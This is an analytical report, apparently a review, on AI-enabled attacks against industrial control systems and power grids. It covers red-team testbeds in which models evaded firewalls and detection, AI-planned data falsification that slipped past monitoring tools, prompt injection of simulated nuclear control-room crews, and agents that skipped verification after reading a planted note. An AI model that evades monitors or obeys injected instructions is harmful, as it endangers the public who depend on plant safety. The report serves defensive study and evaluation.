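Some protections in Booz Allen's testbed worked. Firewalls, separation between network zones, and endpoint protection slowed the models, flagged unusual activity or blocked particular actions. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and in one run a local control setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. But the models often changed method or found another route.

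The motor setting doesn't depend on recognising an attack. If only a person standing at the machine can change such a setting, an intruder on the network can't get around it, however clever or fast. Infocom reports Booz Allen's view that the consequences in a real plant would depend partly on similar mechanical safeguards. Neither article reports how long each protection delayed the models, which an operator would want to know when choosing what to install.

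Booz Allen sells a defence that misleads an attacking AI, for example by planting false leads on a network. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen: Frontier AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* reports that these methods cut the AI's success by more than 95% in the firm's own tests. It would be useful to repeat the eight industrial objectives with and without this product, ideally with someone else running the tests.

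Help Net Security observes that the AI mostly made moves a skilled engineer could also have made. Dragos reached a similar conclusion about an intruder who used commercial AI against Mexican government networks. A trial by the security company Forescout suggests why the models had little reason to attempt anything harder. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* describes how Forescout's researchers used AI to adapt an exploit from one PLC to another whose software was closed to inspection. They first crashed the second PLC, and eventually got the exploit to run their own program on it.

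Forescout's researchers had to guide the AI a great deal, and the last stage of development alone cost more than $500 in model use. When they tried to extend the exploit, they permanently broke the PLC. Forescout concluded that, for now, the difficulty, cost and expertise required would make such an attack less attractive than easier alternatives. Default passwords were one such alternative on Booz Allen's testbed.

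The $500 cost is probably the smallest of these obstacles. Successful runs on Zero Energy also typically cost hundreds of dollars, and TechRadar points out that a government's hackers would hardly notice such a bill. The researchers' expertise is much scarcer than money. The trial shows that experts with AI can adapt the exploit. It is unclear whether AI saved them time, because TechRadar doesn't report how many hours they worked or how long they would have needed without it.

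Simulations leave out lasting damage like that done to the broken PLC. CritBench can restart its simulated device after a mistake, but a ruined controller has to be replaced, so an attacker who practises on real hardware works more slowly and needs spares. In a working plant, the same mistake could be a disaster for the operator.

### Whether monitoring tools notice

An attacker who goes unnoticed can work slowly. *GridStratLLM* (Kellerer and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested how well monitoring tools detect attacks planned by AI models. The testbed, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, connects a commercial SCADA system to industrial controllers for three small renewable power plants (solar, wind and battery storage). A grid can usually make up for the loss of one such plant, so the researchers were especially interested in coordinated attacks on several at once.

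In each round, a program picks an unsafe state at random and prompts a model to plan how to cause it. The model can make up to 25 requests for information, such as recent readings or its last five plans. It then submits a plan for falsifying data sent over the network. Separate software checks the plan and carries it out. The researchers strictly separated research from submission after models responded to rejected plans by gathering more information instead of correcting the errors.

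GPT-5.3-Codex, MiniMax M2.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 436 attacks, 212 of them coordinated, in about 22 hours of recordings. The proportion of coordinated attacks varied a lot, even for the same model. Claude coordinated 62 of its 69 attacks in one session and 23 of 46 in another, so a single session is poor evidence of how a model tends to attack.

Kellerer and Hagenmeyer describe the attacks as evading detection while pushing a plant towards the unsafe state. The AI may be only partly responsible for the evasion. The two monitoring tools look for new connections, ports and protocols but don't examine the values inside messages, so they would tend to miss a false reading on a familiar connection whether a person or a model had chosen it. The study also assumes that the attacker first connected when the commercial tool wasn't raising alarms. To find out what the AI adds,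 the researchers could test human experts' plans and random falsifications against the same tools.

The paper's abstract claims that language models enable even attackers without expert knowledge to coordinate large attacks. But in the experiment, the attacker has already broken in, and the researchers supply the attack software with expert knowledge of the network and its signals. The models did only the planning that remains after a skilled person has finished the reconnaissance. The result is still useful, and the labelled recordings could help others train detectors that do inspect the contents of messages.

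Booz Allen's trial supports the same conclusion. Infocom reports that the firm's models became harder to detect when they used the equipment's native protocols and existing trusted network connections. Booz Allen therefore recommends monitoring for changes to the controllers and the industrial process.

Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) covers another SANS survey, in which only 18% of respondents were very confident that their OT security tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack. The survey's author writes that attackers' entry points are largely the same as a year earlier, but that speed, scale and stealth have changed. This fits the laboratory results, where models mostly used familiar techniques quickly. But the survey relies on what respondents believe they saw, and victims often can't tell whether an attacker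 used AI.

### How to measure a faster attack

To find out whether AI speeds up attacks, testers need to compare people working with AI to people working without it, on the same target and against the same defenders. They could randomly assign participants of similar skill to the two groups and give each group an identical copy of the plant. Both groups should have the internet and ordinary hacking tools, because a real attacker without AI would have them. The defenders may also use AI if they use it against both groups.

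A third group, in which AI works alone, would let testers measure what AI can do separately from how much it helps people. A model might save an expert weeks even if it fails alone, or succeed alone without making a good expert any faster. Cooling Tower and Zero Energy test only AI working alone. According to Help Net Security, AISI didn't measure how much the models on Zero Energy could help a human attacker, although it thought a person steering the agent might improve its results. Testers should also analyse novices and experts separately. Forescout's trial shows that experts can get results with AI, but a novice might not have known what to ask for or when the model was wrong.

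All testers have to start and stop timing at the same points. They should record the time spent waiting for approval separately and report how long it took to build any special tools. They also need to include failed attempts, or a method that rarely works will look fast. Suppose each run on a range takes ten hours and 30% of runs succeed. An attacker who makes one attempt after another will need about 33 hours per success. Given the range of success rates compatible with AISI's 3 out of 10, the time per success could be anywhere from 17 to 91 hours. Running several attempts in parallel would save time but create more activity for defenders to notice.

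Testers should also time each stage of the attack, because a large saving in one stage may make little difference to the total. In a hypothetical attack on a waterworks, three successive stages take people 10, 5 and 60 days, or 75 days in all. If AI makes the first two stages ten times faster, the attack still takes 61.5 days, compared with 7.5 days if it speeds up all three by the same factor.

| Stage | People without AI | First two stages ten times faster | All three ten times faster |
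|---|---|---|---|
| Break into the office network | 10 days | 1 day | 1 day |
| Reach the control network | 5 days | 0.5 days | 0.5 days |
| Learn the process and prepare the damage | 60 days | 60 days | 6 days |
| Total | 75 days | 61.5 days | 7.5 days |
| Time saved | | 18% | 90% |

Speeding up the first two stages tenfold saves only 18%, because they made up 15 of the 75 days. Even if AI finished them instantly, the attack would still take 60 days, a saving of 20%. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the new total time is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* times the old one. Here *p* is 0.2 and *s* is 10, which gives 0.82.

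Zero Energy and Booz Allen's 16-minute run mostly cover the first two stages. In the third, the attacker learns what would harm this particular plant. Thapa and colleagues expect this stage to be the difficult one, and none of these trials compared how long AI and people take to complete it. Booz Allen's models did explore unfamiliar equipment quickly, so the stage may well be getting shorter. Some of it might also be waiting, for instance for a period of high demand, which AI can't speed up. If 20 of the stage's 60 days were waiting and everything else in the 75-day attack became ten times faster, the attack would take 25.5 days, or 66% less time.

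How much a time saving helps the attacker depends on when the defenders would discover the intrusion. If they would discover it on day 30, cutting the attack from 75 days to 61.5 achieves nothing, while cutting it to 7.5 lets the attacker finish more than three weeks before discovery. If they would discover it on day 70, even the 18% saving, to 61.5 days, is enough. Testers also have to record when the defenders notice each group, because an agent that tries many things in quick succession may set off alarms that a patient human intruder would have avoided, and so be discovered sooner.

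## How failures spread between computer networks and physical systems

The harm an attack does to the public depends on what happens after the attacker's last command. Customers may never notice a stopped pump if the storage tank is full, but a single open breaker could black out a city. Thapa and colleagues say there is little evidence on how AI might affect the spread of such failures. They add that research testbeds usually model one bounded system, while real utilities depend on each other and on shared suppliers.

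### Four routes to an outage

An intruder can move from IT to OT and operate the equipment, as happened at electricity companies in Ukraine in December 2015. *Generative AI and LLMs for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Yigit, Ferrag and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting power cut as the first caused by a cyberattack. The attack began with phishing (deceptive messages) and left customers without electricity for about six hours. AISI's Cooling Tower and Booz Allen's testbed both imitate this route, so it is the best tested of the four routes.

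Operators may also shut down a working plant because its IT has failed. In May 2021, criminals broke into the office network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from Texas to the US east coast. They used ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Colonial shut down the pipeline to contain the attack. It stayed shut for about five days, and many petrol stations in the south-east ran out of fuel. A test that measured only whether the attacker had reached a controller would record this attack as a failure.

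An AI agent that took over an office network, as some did on The Last Ones, might stop a plant in the same way. To find out, testers would have to include the plant's dependence on its office systems in the test. For example, a waterworks might order chlorine through an office system and keep nine days' supply on site. If staff restored the system and got a delivery within five days, customers would notice nothing, but if that took twelve days, the plant would have no chlorine for three. The attack is the same in both cases, so a useful score would have to include the recovery time.

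Physical overload can spread a failure without any further hacking. When a power line goes out of service, the electricity it carried flows along other lines. If that overloads them, their relays disconnect them too, which pushes more electricity onto the remaining lines.

Lastly, many sites may rely on the same model, supplier or data, so one fault can affect them all at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of civilisational risk, calls this common-mode failure and distinguishes it from failures that spread from one service to another. If two waterworks fail in the same hour, one might have infected the other, or both might have installed the same faulty update. A firewall between them would help only in the first case.

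Buying from several vendors may not prevent shared failures. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that insurers that use different vendors still share a risk if the vendors all build on the same foundation model (a large, general-purpose model that others adapt). The same should be true of utilities that buy forecasting tools. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says a small number of similar models will probably power many AI agents, which would then share weaknesses.

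### The same breaker on two different days

Whether an attack overloads power lines can depend on its timing. In an invented example, a city gets all its power through three identical lines, each rated at 120 MW, which share the load equally. On a hot afternoon the city uses 300 MW, so each line carries 100 MW. An intruder opens the breaker on one line. The other two now have to carry 150 MW each, so their relays disconnect them and the city loses all power.

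At night the city uses 220 MW, and each line carries about 73 MW. The same action puts 110 MW on each of the other two lines, which is within their rating, so the city keeps its power. The two lines would be overloaded only if the city used more than 240 MW, the most they can carry together. A benchmark that checks only the breaker's position, as CritBench does, would give the intruder the same score in both cases.

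The afternoon case is a little unfair to grid operators, who generally try to run a grid so that it survives the loss of any one component. An operator who followed this rule would have started a local power station or reduced demand before the total passed 240 MW. But the rule doesn't protect against losing two lines, which even at night would put all 220 MW on the third line and trip it.

*Flipping the Coins* (2026), a paper on training physical simulators, includes a larger version of this test. The simulated operator sets generation so that if any single line is lost, no other line would exceed its rated limit. The simulation then removes two lines, recalculates the flows, and disconnects every line that has reached its limit. Of 600 test cases, 96 (16%) cascaded. Real grids may cascade less or more often, partly because the simulation was more likely to remove heavily loaded lines and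 partly because the lines' true limits differed from those the operator knew.

Common-mode failure makes double losses much more likely. If two lines each fail on one day in 100, independently of each other, both will fail on the same day about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years. If they fail only because of a bug in software they share, each still fails on one day in 100, but they always fail together, so double losses are 100 times as frequent. *The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management* (2026), a review, notes that correlated initial outages can materially change the risk of a cascading blackout.

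### Interdependent-network models

Researchers study larger systems with simulations, the simplest of which treat infrastructure as points (nodes) connected by links. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) proposed an influential model of this kind in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*. It has two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station needs one particular computer, and each computer needs one particular station.

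The simulation begins by removing some nodes at random from one network, along with their partners in the other. This breaks the first network into clusters, and only the largest cluster keeps working. Every node outside it stops, which stops its partner in the other network. The second network then breaks up further, which disables more nodes in the first, and so on until no more nodes fail.

The researchers solved the model exactly for large networks with random links. If each node has *k* links on average, a single network keeps a large working cluster when more than 1/*k* of its nodes survive the initial damage. For two coupled networks, the fraction must be above 2.4554/*k*. (The paper's abstract gives 2.445, which seems to be a slip.) With an average of four links per node, a single network loses its large working cluster when the initial damage removes 75% of its nodes, while the coupled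 pair loses its cluster at only 39%.

The coupled pair also fails with less warning. In a single network, the working cluster shrinks gradually to nothing as the damage increases. In the coupled pair with four links per node, the working cluster drops from about 31% of all nodes just above the threshold to nothing just below it. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes this abrupt collapse as the visible sign of the vulnerability that dependence creates.

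Among coupled networks with the same average number of links per node, those with a wider spread between hubs and poorly connected nodes turned out to be more fragile. A hub can fail when it depends on a poorly connected node in the other network and that node is cut off. In a single network, by contrast, a few very well-connected hubs normally protect against random damage.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Every node fails immediately when its partner does, which rules out backup batteries and manual control. The model also leaves out power flow, so a node with the right connections works no matter how much load it would carry.

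### Why a map of the grid mispredicts blackouts

Electricity flows over all available paths according to physical laws, so the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles from the last. In a map-based model, by contrast, a failure usually affects the nodes next to it. In the three-line example, a map would show the city still connected by two lines after the first breaker opened, whether the load was 300 MW or 220 MW.

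Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, simulated random failures and deliberate attacks in 40 areas of the eastern US grid and measured the damage in two ways. The first was connectivity loss, a map-based measure of the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach. The second was the amount of demand left unmet in a power-flow model, which recalculates the flow on every line after each failure.

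The correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was 0.477, so connectivity loss accounted for only about 23% of the variation in blackout size. For random failures, the correlation was 0.210. Many disturbances that cut connectivity by less than 10% produced very large blackouts. In the power-flow model, losing ten nodes that carried little power caused an average blackout of 5%, compared with 20% for ten nodes chosen at random. This result conflicts with the argument in an earlier map-based study that attacks on low-power nodes could do disproportionate damage.

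The two approaches agreed on some broad trends, for instance that most deliberate attacks do more damage than random failures. But they disagreed on individual cases, and the map-based measure seems unsuitable for judging whether a particular attack would cause a blackout, which a benchmark would need to do. The power-flow model isn't necessarily right either, since it also simplifies the grid considerably, for example by leaving out most of what human operators do.

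In *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids*, Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017) compared their power-flow model with historical outage records. They used data on the grid of the United States and southern Canada, which has more than 100,000 transmission lines, in 46 conditions between 2008 and 2013. Each simulation removes three lines and calculates where their power goes. The lines that carry it heat up, and when one overheats and fails, the model recalculates the flows. If the grid splits into parts, the model balances supply and demand in each.

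Only 10.8% of the links in the grid failed from overload in any simulation. Far fewer lines were vulnerable under any one condition, with an average of 48 in Texas, or 0.6% of the total. A disturbance that did nothing under one condition could start a large cascade under another, and in one case three initial failures led to 254. Large cascades were disproportionately likely when the first failures were close to vulnerable lines.

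The maps and data are too old to identify today's weak points because the mix of power stations has changed a lot since 2013. But the study suggests that a benchmark with one breaker and one level of demand would be a poor sample. A random attack might most often cause no blackout, with a few combinations of place and time accounting for most of the expected damage.

### Simulating the grid and its communications together

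Power-flow models usually leave out the computer network that operators use to run the grid. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, simulated both together. They paired a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid with a communication network of the same size, made by copying the grid and rerouting 10% of the links. In the main comparison, they disabled 5% of the nodes at random and varied how many grid nodes were connected to the communication network.

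When a line is overloaded and a working communication path exists, the control centre can cut off some customers or order a generator to produce less. The researchers tried three versions of this setup. In one, batteries keep the communication nodes running through any power cut. In another, a communication node may fail when its area loses power, with a 50% chance if the area has lost half its supply. In the harshest version, generators and customers also lose power as soon as their communication node fails.

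More connections made the grid more robust in the first two versions and less robust in the harshest one, which the researchers consider unrealistic. When they ran Buldyrev's kind of model on the same grid, every additional connection made it less robust. The results differ because a map-based model like Buldyrev's includes the ways a communication network can fail but leaves out what the network is used for. Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014), in *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*, also concluded that such studies must include power flows. The warning still appears in recent work, such as *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026).

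Communication can limit the blackout in the three-line city. After the intruder opens one breaker when demand is 300 MW, the remaining lines can carry 240 MW. If the control centre cuts off 60 MW of demand before the relays trip, 80% of the city keeps its power. Without a working connection, the control centre can't make that cut and the whole city loses power.

However, these findings apply better to storms than to attacks. In Korkali's model, nodes fail at random and the communication network delivers either a correct message or nothing, whereas an intruder could send a false message. If the control centre saw a forged reading of 100 MW on each line, it would have no reason to cut demand, so the connection would not help. If it also acted on a forged reading of 200 MW, the intruder could cause a power cut without opening any breaker. A joint simulation for testing AI attackers would therefore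 have to include false messages as well as missing ones.

### Experiments in which AI is the fault

There are very few experiments from 2025 or 2026 in which an AI fault or an AI agent sets off a cascade. The closest, *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026), studies errors that pass between AI programs on a simulated rural power network. One program forecasts demand and renewable output, and another estimates the voltage at each point in the network. Every 15 minutes, a small language model uses both results to charge or discharge batteries and limit the output of wind and solar plants.

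The researchers injected errors such as wrong units, swapped locations and out-of-date values. Only 3 of the 257 episodes that began in the forecaster or the estimator (about 1.2%) led to an unsafe action. These errors mostly spread only as far as the language model's messages. Most of the unsafe actions came from errors injected into the language model. In the worst case, a unit error raised the voltage to 1.067 times its normal value, and seven points on the network exceeded the limit of 1.05.

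This result is mildly reassuring about chains of AI programs, at least on this network. One possible reason for it is that the language model learned from a controller that always kept voltages slightly inside the limits, which left room for small errors. The experiment doesn't show how well the chain would withstand an attack, because the researchers chose errors and times at random, while an adversary would look for the three episodes that worked and repeat them.

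In GridAnchor, Bahi and Masrur measured voltages outside the permitted range but not customers' loss of power, and their model has no relays that could trip and spread the problem. Thapa and colleagues describe a longer chain in which a manipulated forecast leads to a bad decision about generation, relays disconnect equipment, and several systems fail. GridAnchor covers roughly the first half of this chain. Thapa and colleagues also worry that AI protection systems might react to each other and amplify a disturbance, which GridAnchor doesn't test.

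Two protections applied at the last step each prevented every voltage violation on the 16 test days. GridAnchor, the researchers' checking system, compares the programs' outputs with measurements and a model of the grid. The other, a much simpler filter, adjusts every action to fit the limits without trying to detect errors. It discarded more renewable energy, 50.0 MWh compared with 32.7 MWh for GridAnchor.

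Much other research uses AI to stop cascades. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (2025), an AI that learned by trial and error to adjust generators succeeded in 95.5% of 1,000 runs on a small test grid and 97.8% on a larger one. A fixed rule of running every generator at half power succeeded in 85.6% and 97.0%, so the AI's advantage on the larger grid could be chance. Running every generator at full power succeeded in 93.3% of runs on the small grid but only 8.4% on the larger one, so a utility that tested a controller only on a small model of its grid could badly misjudge how well it would work.

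Simulated attackers can be misleading too. The controller in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) completed 189 of 208 scenarios in a competition where attacks disconnect lines without warning. The competition's rules cancel an attack on a region if one of the lines it could target there is already out of service. The controller could therefore prevent attacks by disconnecting a line itself, which would do little to deter a real adversary. The paper proposes replacing the simulated attacker with one that adapts its timing and targets to interrupt as much supply as possible.

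Researchers could adapt these simulators to test whether AI causes cascades. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes a 59-line grid in Grid2Op, a widely used grid simulator, as prone to frequent overload cascades under naive control. Testers could give a language model control of that grid, plant false statements in the documents it reads, and count the additional collapses.

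### Measuring the harm to the public

Counting collapses would be better than checking a breaker, but it treats all collapses alike. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio et al., 2025) uses survive time, the number of steps before a blackout. Two controllers could have the same survive time even if one's blackout affected a village and the other's a whole region.

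Two simple measures would distinguish those cases: the number of people without service and the energy not supplied, which is the missing power multiplied by how long it is missing. The table applies both to the three-line city, assuming that each megawatt serves 1,000 people and that repairs take four hours.

| After the intruder opens one breaker | Score for opening the breaker | People without power | Energy not supplied |
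|---|---|---|---|
| Demand is 220 MW and the other lines hold | Full marks | 0 | 0 MWh |
| Demand is 300 MW and the control centre cuts 60 MW in time | Full marks | 60,000 | 240 MWh |
| Demand is 300 MW and all the lines trip | Full marks | 300,000 | 1,200 MWh |

Neither measure is enough by itself, because the number of people affected doesn't show whether an outage lasted ten minutes or ten days, and the amount of energy not supplied doesn't show whether an aluminium smelter or a hospital lost power. For water, testers would count both the litres not delivered and the litres delivered that were unsafe to drink, since a measure of supply alone would count unsafe water as a success.

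Equipment losses need their own entry because they affect how long recovery takes. Operators can reclose a breaker in minutes, but replacing a large transformer may take many months. Testers could list each item the attack destroyed and how long it usually takes to replace.

Recovery is already a standard topic in reliability engineering, where Yigit and colleagues list mean time to failure, mean time to repair and availability among the usual measures. Availability, which Ho measured with regular checks, is the mean time to failure divided by the sum of the mean times to failure and repair. But a system that is down for one hour after every 99 hours of operation has 99% availability, and so does one that is down for 100 hours after every 9,900. A town's water tank might cover the one-hour outages but not one of more than four days, so testers should report the longest outage as well as the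 average.

Thapa and colleagues propose measuring the time from the start of unsafe behaviour until someone has contained it, a measure that applies before the damage is complete. It includes the time to check the alarm, decide what to do, get approval and confirm that the action worked. In the three-line city, suppose the relays trip after ten minutes of overload. An operator who cuts 60 MW after eight minutes keeps the power on for 240,000 people, but they all lose power if the cut takes twelve minutes. Even if a detector raises the alarm in one second, the relays will trip before the operator acts if the other steps take fifteen minutes.

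To attribute an outage to an attack, testers also need to know what would have happened without it. Bahi and Masrur checked this for individual errors by rerunning each program with correct inputs. If a program's error disappeared, they counted it as one that an earlier program had passed on. A benchmark could do the same for a whole plant by running each scenario with and without the AI attacker, keeping the weather, demand and equipment faults the same. The difference between the two runs would be the harm the attacker caused.

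Testers would then repeat the pair of runs under many conditions and report both the average and the worst result. If the city's demand exceeded 240 MW in 10% of hours, an intruder who opened one breaker at a random time could cause a blackout in 10% of attempts. An intruder who could read the SCADA display could wait until demand exceeded 240 MW, such as on a hot afternoon.

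## AI systems that hold control, and human approval

An intruder who waits for a hot afternoon still has to get a command to a breaker. If the utility has installed an AI system that can open breakers, the intruder might only need to deceive that system. The danger then depends on what the AI is allowed to do without human approval, and on whether the people who approve its actions would notice a harmful one.

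### Four levels of authority

An AI system in a plant can advise, act after approval, act unless someone stops it, or act alone. The same model could work at any of these levels, because the software and rules around it determine the level.

AI systems that only advise operators are the best documented. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision support tools in a grid control room. When power lines become congested, GridOptions offers operators several plans for relieving the congestion, and the operators keep full control. In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026) propose an assistant that would run simulation tools for planning engineers and trainee operators, a use further from the live grid.

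Some AI systems prepare an action but carry it out only after a person approves it. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) describes software of this kind for a simulated copy of a transmission network, where a language model can't bypass the operator's approval. The attacking models in Booz Allen's trial also waited for a person's approval before anything physical happened.

Public examples of AI that acts unless stopped are hard to find in real plants. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest, testing teams of AI operators in a simulated nuclear control room. The team carries out low-impact actions directly, but high-impact actions need approval from a simple program that stands in for a person. In some settings, an AI safety adviser can also veto the rest of the team's decisions.

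In two systems, neither of which runs a waterworks, a language model acts alone. One, cited in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026), is a spray-coating machine whose settings the model can change. Nothing between the model and the controller checks whether a change is safe, although the machine's researchers noted that they could add a check. In the other, GridAnchor, the model charges batteries and limits wind and solar output in simulation.

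The levels describe formal authority. Thapa and colleagues warn that the gap between formal and actual control can widen because AI is opaque and can act faster than people can check it. A system that needs approval is in practice acting alone if its operator approves everything.

### Gaining control without breaking into a controller

*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, Georgetown University, 2020) distinguishes direct from indirect manipulation. In direct manipulation, an attacker sends harmful commands or changes a controller's program. In indirect manipulation, the attacker falsifies data so that the controller or the operator causes the harm. For example, if falsified sensor data shows low pressure in a pipeline, a correctly working controller may raise the real pressure until the pipe breaks or a safety mechanism cuts in. An AI controller that relies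 on the same data has the same weakness.

*Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 101 studies and sorts attacks on industrial AI by when they happen. A poisoning attack corrupts what a model learns. For example, an attacker might label past readings from failing pumps as healthy, so that a model trained on them later misses the signs of failure. An evasion attack slightly alters the inputs to a model during use so that it misjudges them, without changing the model itself. In an extraction attack, the attacker queries the model repeatedly to learn how it works, which can help in planning an evasion attack.

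Attackers can also exploit a language model through the documents it reads, as in Thapa and colleagues' scenario of the tired grid operator. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, attributes prompt injection to the blurred boundary between data and instructions. A model receives both as text and may mistake one for the other. An attacker can give the agent an instruction directly, by typing it, or indirectly, by planting it in something the agent will read. The indirect method suits an outsider, who may be able to email a utility but has no account on its systems.

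What the attacker gains depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only write summaries could mislead a reader. If the agent can also change set points, the PLC would accept the attacker's change because it arrives as a correctly formed command from an authorised source.

### Experiments in simulated nuclear plants

Designers want small modular reactors to be able to run remotely and autonomously. Software would read the sensors, classify the event (as a tripped coolant pump, for instance) and choose a response. An attacker who made the classifier mistake one event for another could cause the wrong response without sending a command.

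In *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory, Spirito, Gomez and colleagues (2022) tested whether this is feasible. They gave teams at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Idaho State University six attack scenarios, including poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and an insider who works out how a model behaves. The teams used simulated reactors and a testbed that connected real hardware to a simulation. Each team subverted a machine learning system, and in some cases the system misclassified transients, which are temporary disturbances such as a pump trip.

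The result shows that skilled researchers can carry out such attacks, but it does not measure how often an outsider would succeed against a reactor's own models. Spirito and colleagues advise reactor designers to protect the training data as well as the finished model, and to set up their own teams to attack both.

NRT-Bench tests language models instead of classifiers. Five AI agents act as a plant's control-room crew, including a senior operator with final command and a safety adviser. Attackers can send up to ten messages per session while posing as an outside body, a manager, a vendor or another AI system. An attack succeeds if the plant loses one of six critical safety functions, which the simulator determines without an AI judge. The software classifies each action by its type, the equipment and the state of the plant, so an agent can't get around the rules by describing a dangerous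 action as routine.

Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attack sessions against four models. The plant lost a safety function in 8.7% of sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in up to 12.1% with the others. Fifty sessions defeated at least one model, but none defeated all four. The researchers suggest that a panel of all four, each with a veto, might have blocked every attack, though they treat this as an upper bound. Replaying attacks can't measure how many legitimate actions such a panel would block.

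The recorded messages didn't change in response to each model's replies, so these rates may understate the danger from a persistent attacker. When the researchers generated new attacks against two of the models, the plant lost a safety function in 23.7% of sessions with GPT-5.4 mini and 37.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The sessions also differed in other ways, so adaptation may not explain the whole increase.

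The AI safety adviser helped the GPT-5.4 mini crew and may have harmed the Claude Haiku 4.5 crew. With every optional protection on and the plant starting in a steady state, adding the adviser cut the attack success rate for the GPT crew from 20.8% to 1.4%. For the Claude crew, the rate rose from 33.3% to 43.1%. With 72 sessions per setting, that rise could be chance, but the adviser clearly didn't give the Claude crew the same protection. The adviser ran on the same model as the rest of the crew, and the Claude version approved many requests from false authority figures that the GPT version opposed.

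Some attackers tried to trick the approval program. Among the new attacks, the plant lost a safety function in 37.5% of these sessions with GPT-5.4 mini and 49.2% with Claude Haiku 4.5. A human approver might have been more suspicious than a program with fixed rules, or easier to rush. The simulator is also an abstract, text-based model, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a real reactor would respond.

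### When an agent and its safety check use the same data

Many designs for grid agents put a safety check between the AI and the equipment. The agent proposes an action, a conventional program simulates the result, and the action goes ahead only if the simulated grid stays within its limits. Xia tested what happens when the agent and the check rely on the same false readings.

The test used a simulated neighbourhood grid with 26 solar installations. Too much solar power pushes the voltage up, so the operator caps how much each installation may export. In each of 1,654 cases, a request to lift some of the caps would leave the highest voltage just below or just above the limit of 1.05 times normal. The check estimated the current voltages from the available readings, predicted how much the request would raise them, and approved it if the resulting voltages stayed within the limit. It also ran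 standard tests for faulty data.

The check approved 3% of unsafe requests in normal conditions and 95% when an attacker falsified the readings from the solar installations. The tests for faulty data look for readings that disagree with the rest of the estimate, but neighbourhood grids have few sensors, so there are few other readings to contradict a false one. In Xia's estimator, a change to a solar installation's reported power typically shifted the corresponding estimate by about 99% of that change, leaving about 1% as a visible discrepancy.

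| Safety check | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation and tests for faulty data | 95% | 3% |
| The same with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| No extra margin, but a second reading from the solar installations | 94% | 3% |
| No extra margin, but four independent smart-meter readings | 3% | 21% |

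The smart meters worked because the attacker couldn't alter them and the check used their readings directly. The check added the predicted rise to each meter's measured voltage and rejected the request if any total exceeded the limit. For example, if the false data put the current voltage at 1.01 and the predicted rise is 0.03, the total of 1.04 is within the limit. But if a meter reads 1.03, the total is 1.06 and the check rejects the request.

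When Xia instead blended the meter readings into the overall estimate, the false solar readings largely outweighed them. When both methods were tuned to give similar numbers of false rejections, blending approved 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the direct check.

The 3% figure also depended on the attacker targeting the ordinary check. When Xia let the attacker adapt to the new check, a strengthened version of the new check approved 87% of unsafe requests because it still used readings the attacker controlled to predict the voltage rise. Predicting the rise from the operator's own settings reduced the approval rate to 20%. Xia also found that errors in the utility's records could mislead the check even without an attacker.

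Three Claude 5.5 models then took the agent's role, with tools for estimating voltages and reading smart meters. They usually checked the estimates against the meter readings without being told to, and none of the 174 unsafe requests in the basic attack tests led to a violation. But Xia repeated one set of tests with a planted note saying that verification wasn't required. Haiku, the smallest model, then approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all in the wrong places, and Opus approved none.

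A compulsory check outside the agent stopped all three of these approvals. In a later experiment, Haiku and Sonnet could call a similar check themselves and did so in at least 93% of cases. Making it compulsory didn't reduce violations further, because nearly all the remaining ones came from errors in the check. So a compulsory check protects against an agent that skips verification, but not against errors in the check itself. Xia tested only one network and one family of models, and the differences between the models rest on a few cases.

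A check also has to account for the current state of the equipment. In an example from Taukoor and colleagues, the command "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is safe unless something is blocking the machine's protective light beam. They built 15 pairs of cases with the same command but different right answers, and gave a model credit only if it got both cases in a pair right.

Without the machine's state, none of the four models reliably told safe commands from unsafe ones. One model allowed every command and another refused every one. The second scored higher on ordinary accuracy only because most of the cases were unsafe. With the state, the four models got 0, 4, 11 and 13 pairs right. These were small open-weight models, and newer ones would probably do better with the state, but neither a model nor a human approver can reliably judge these commands from the command alone.

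### Prompt injection of agents with tools

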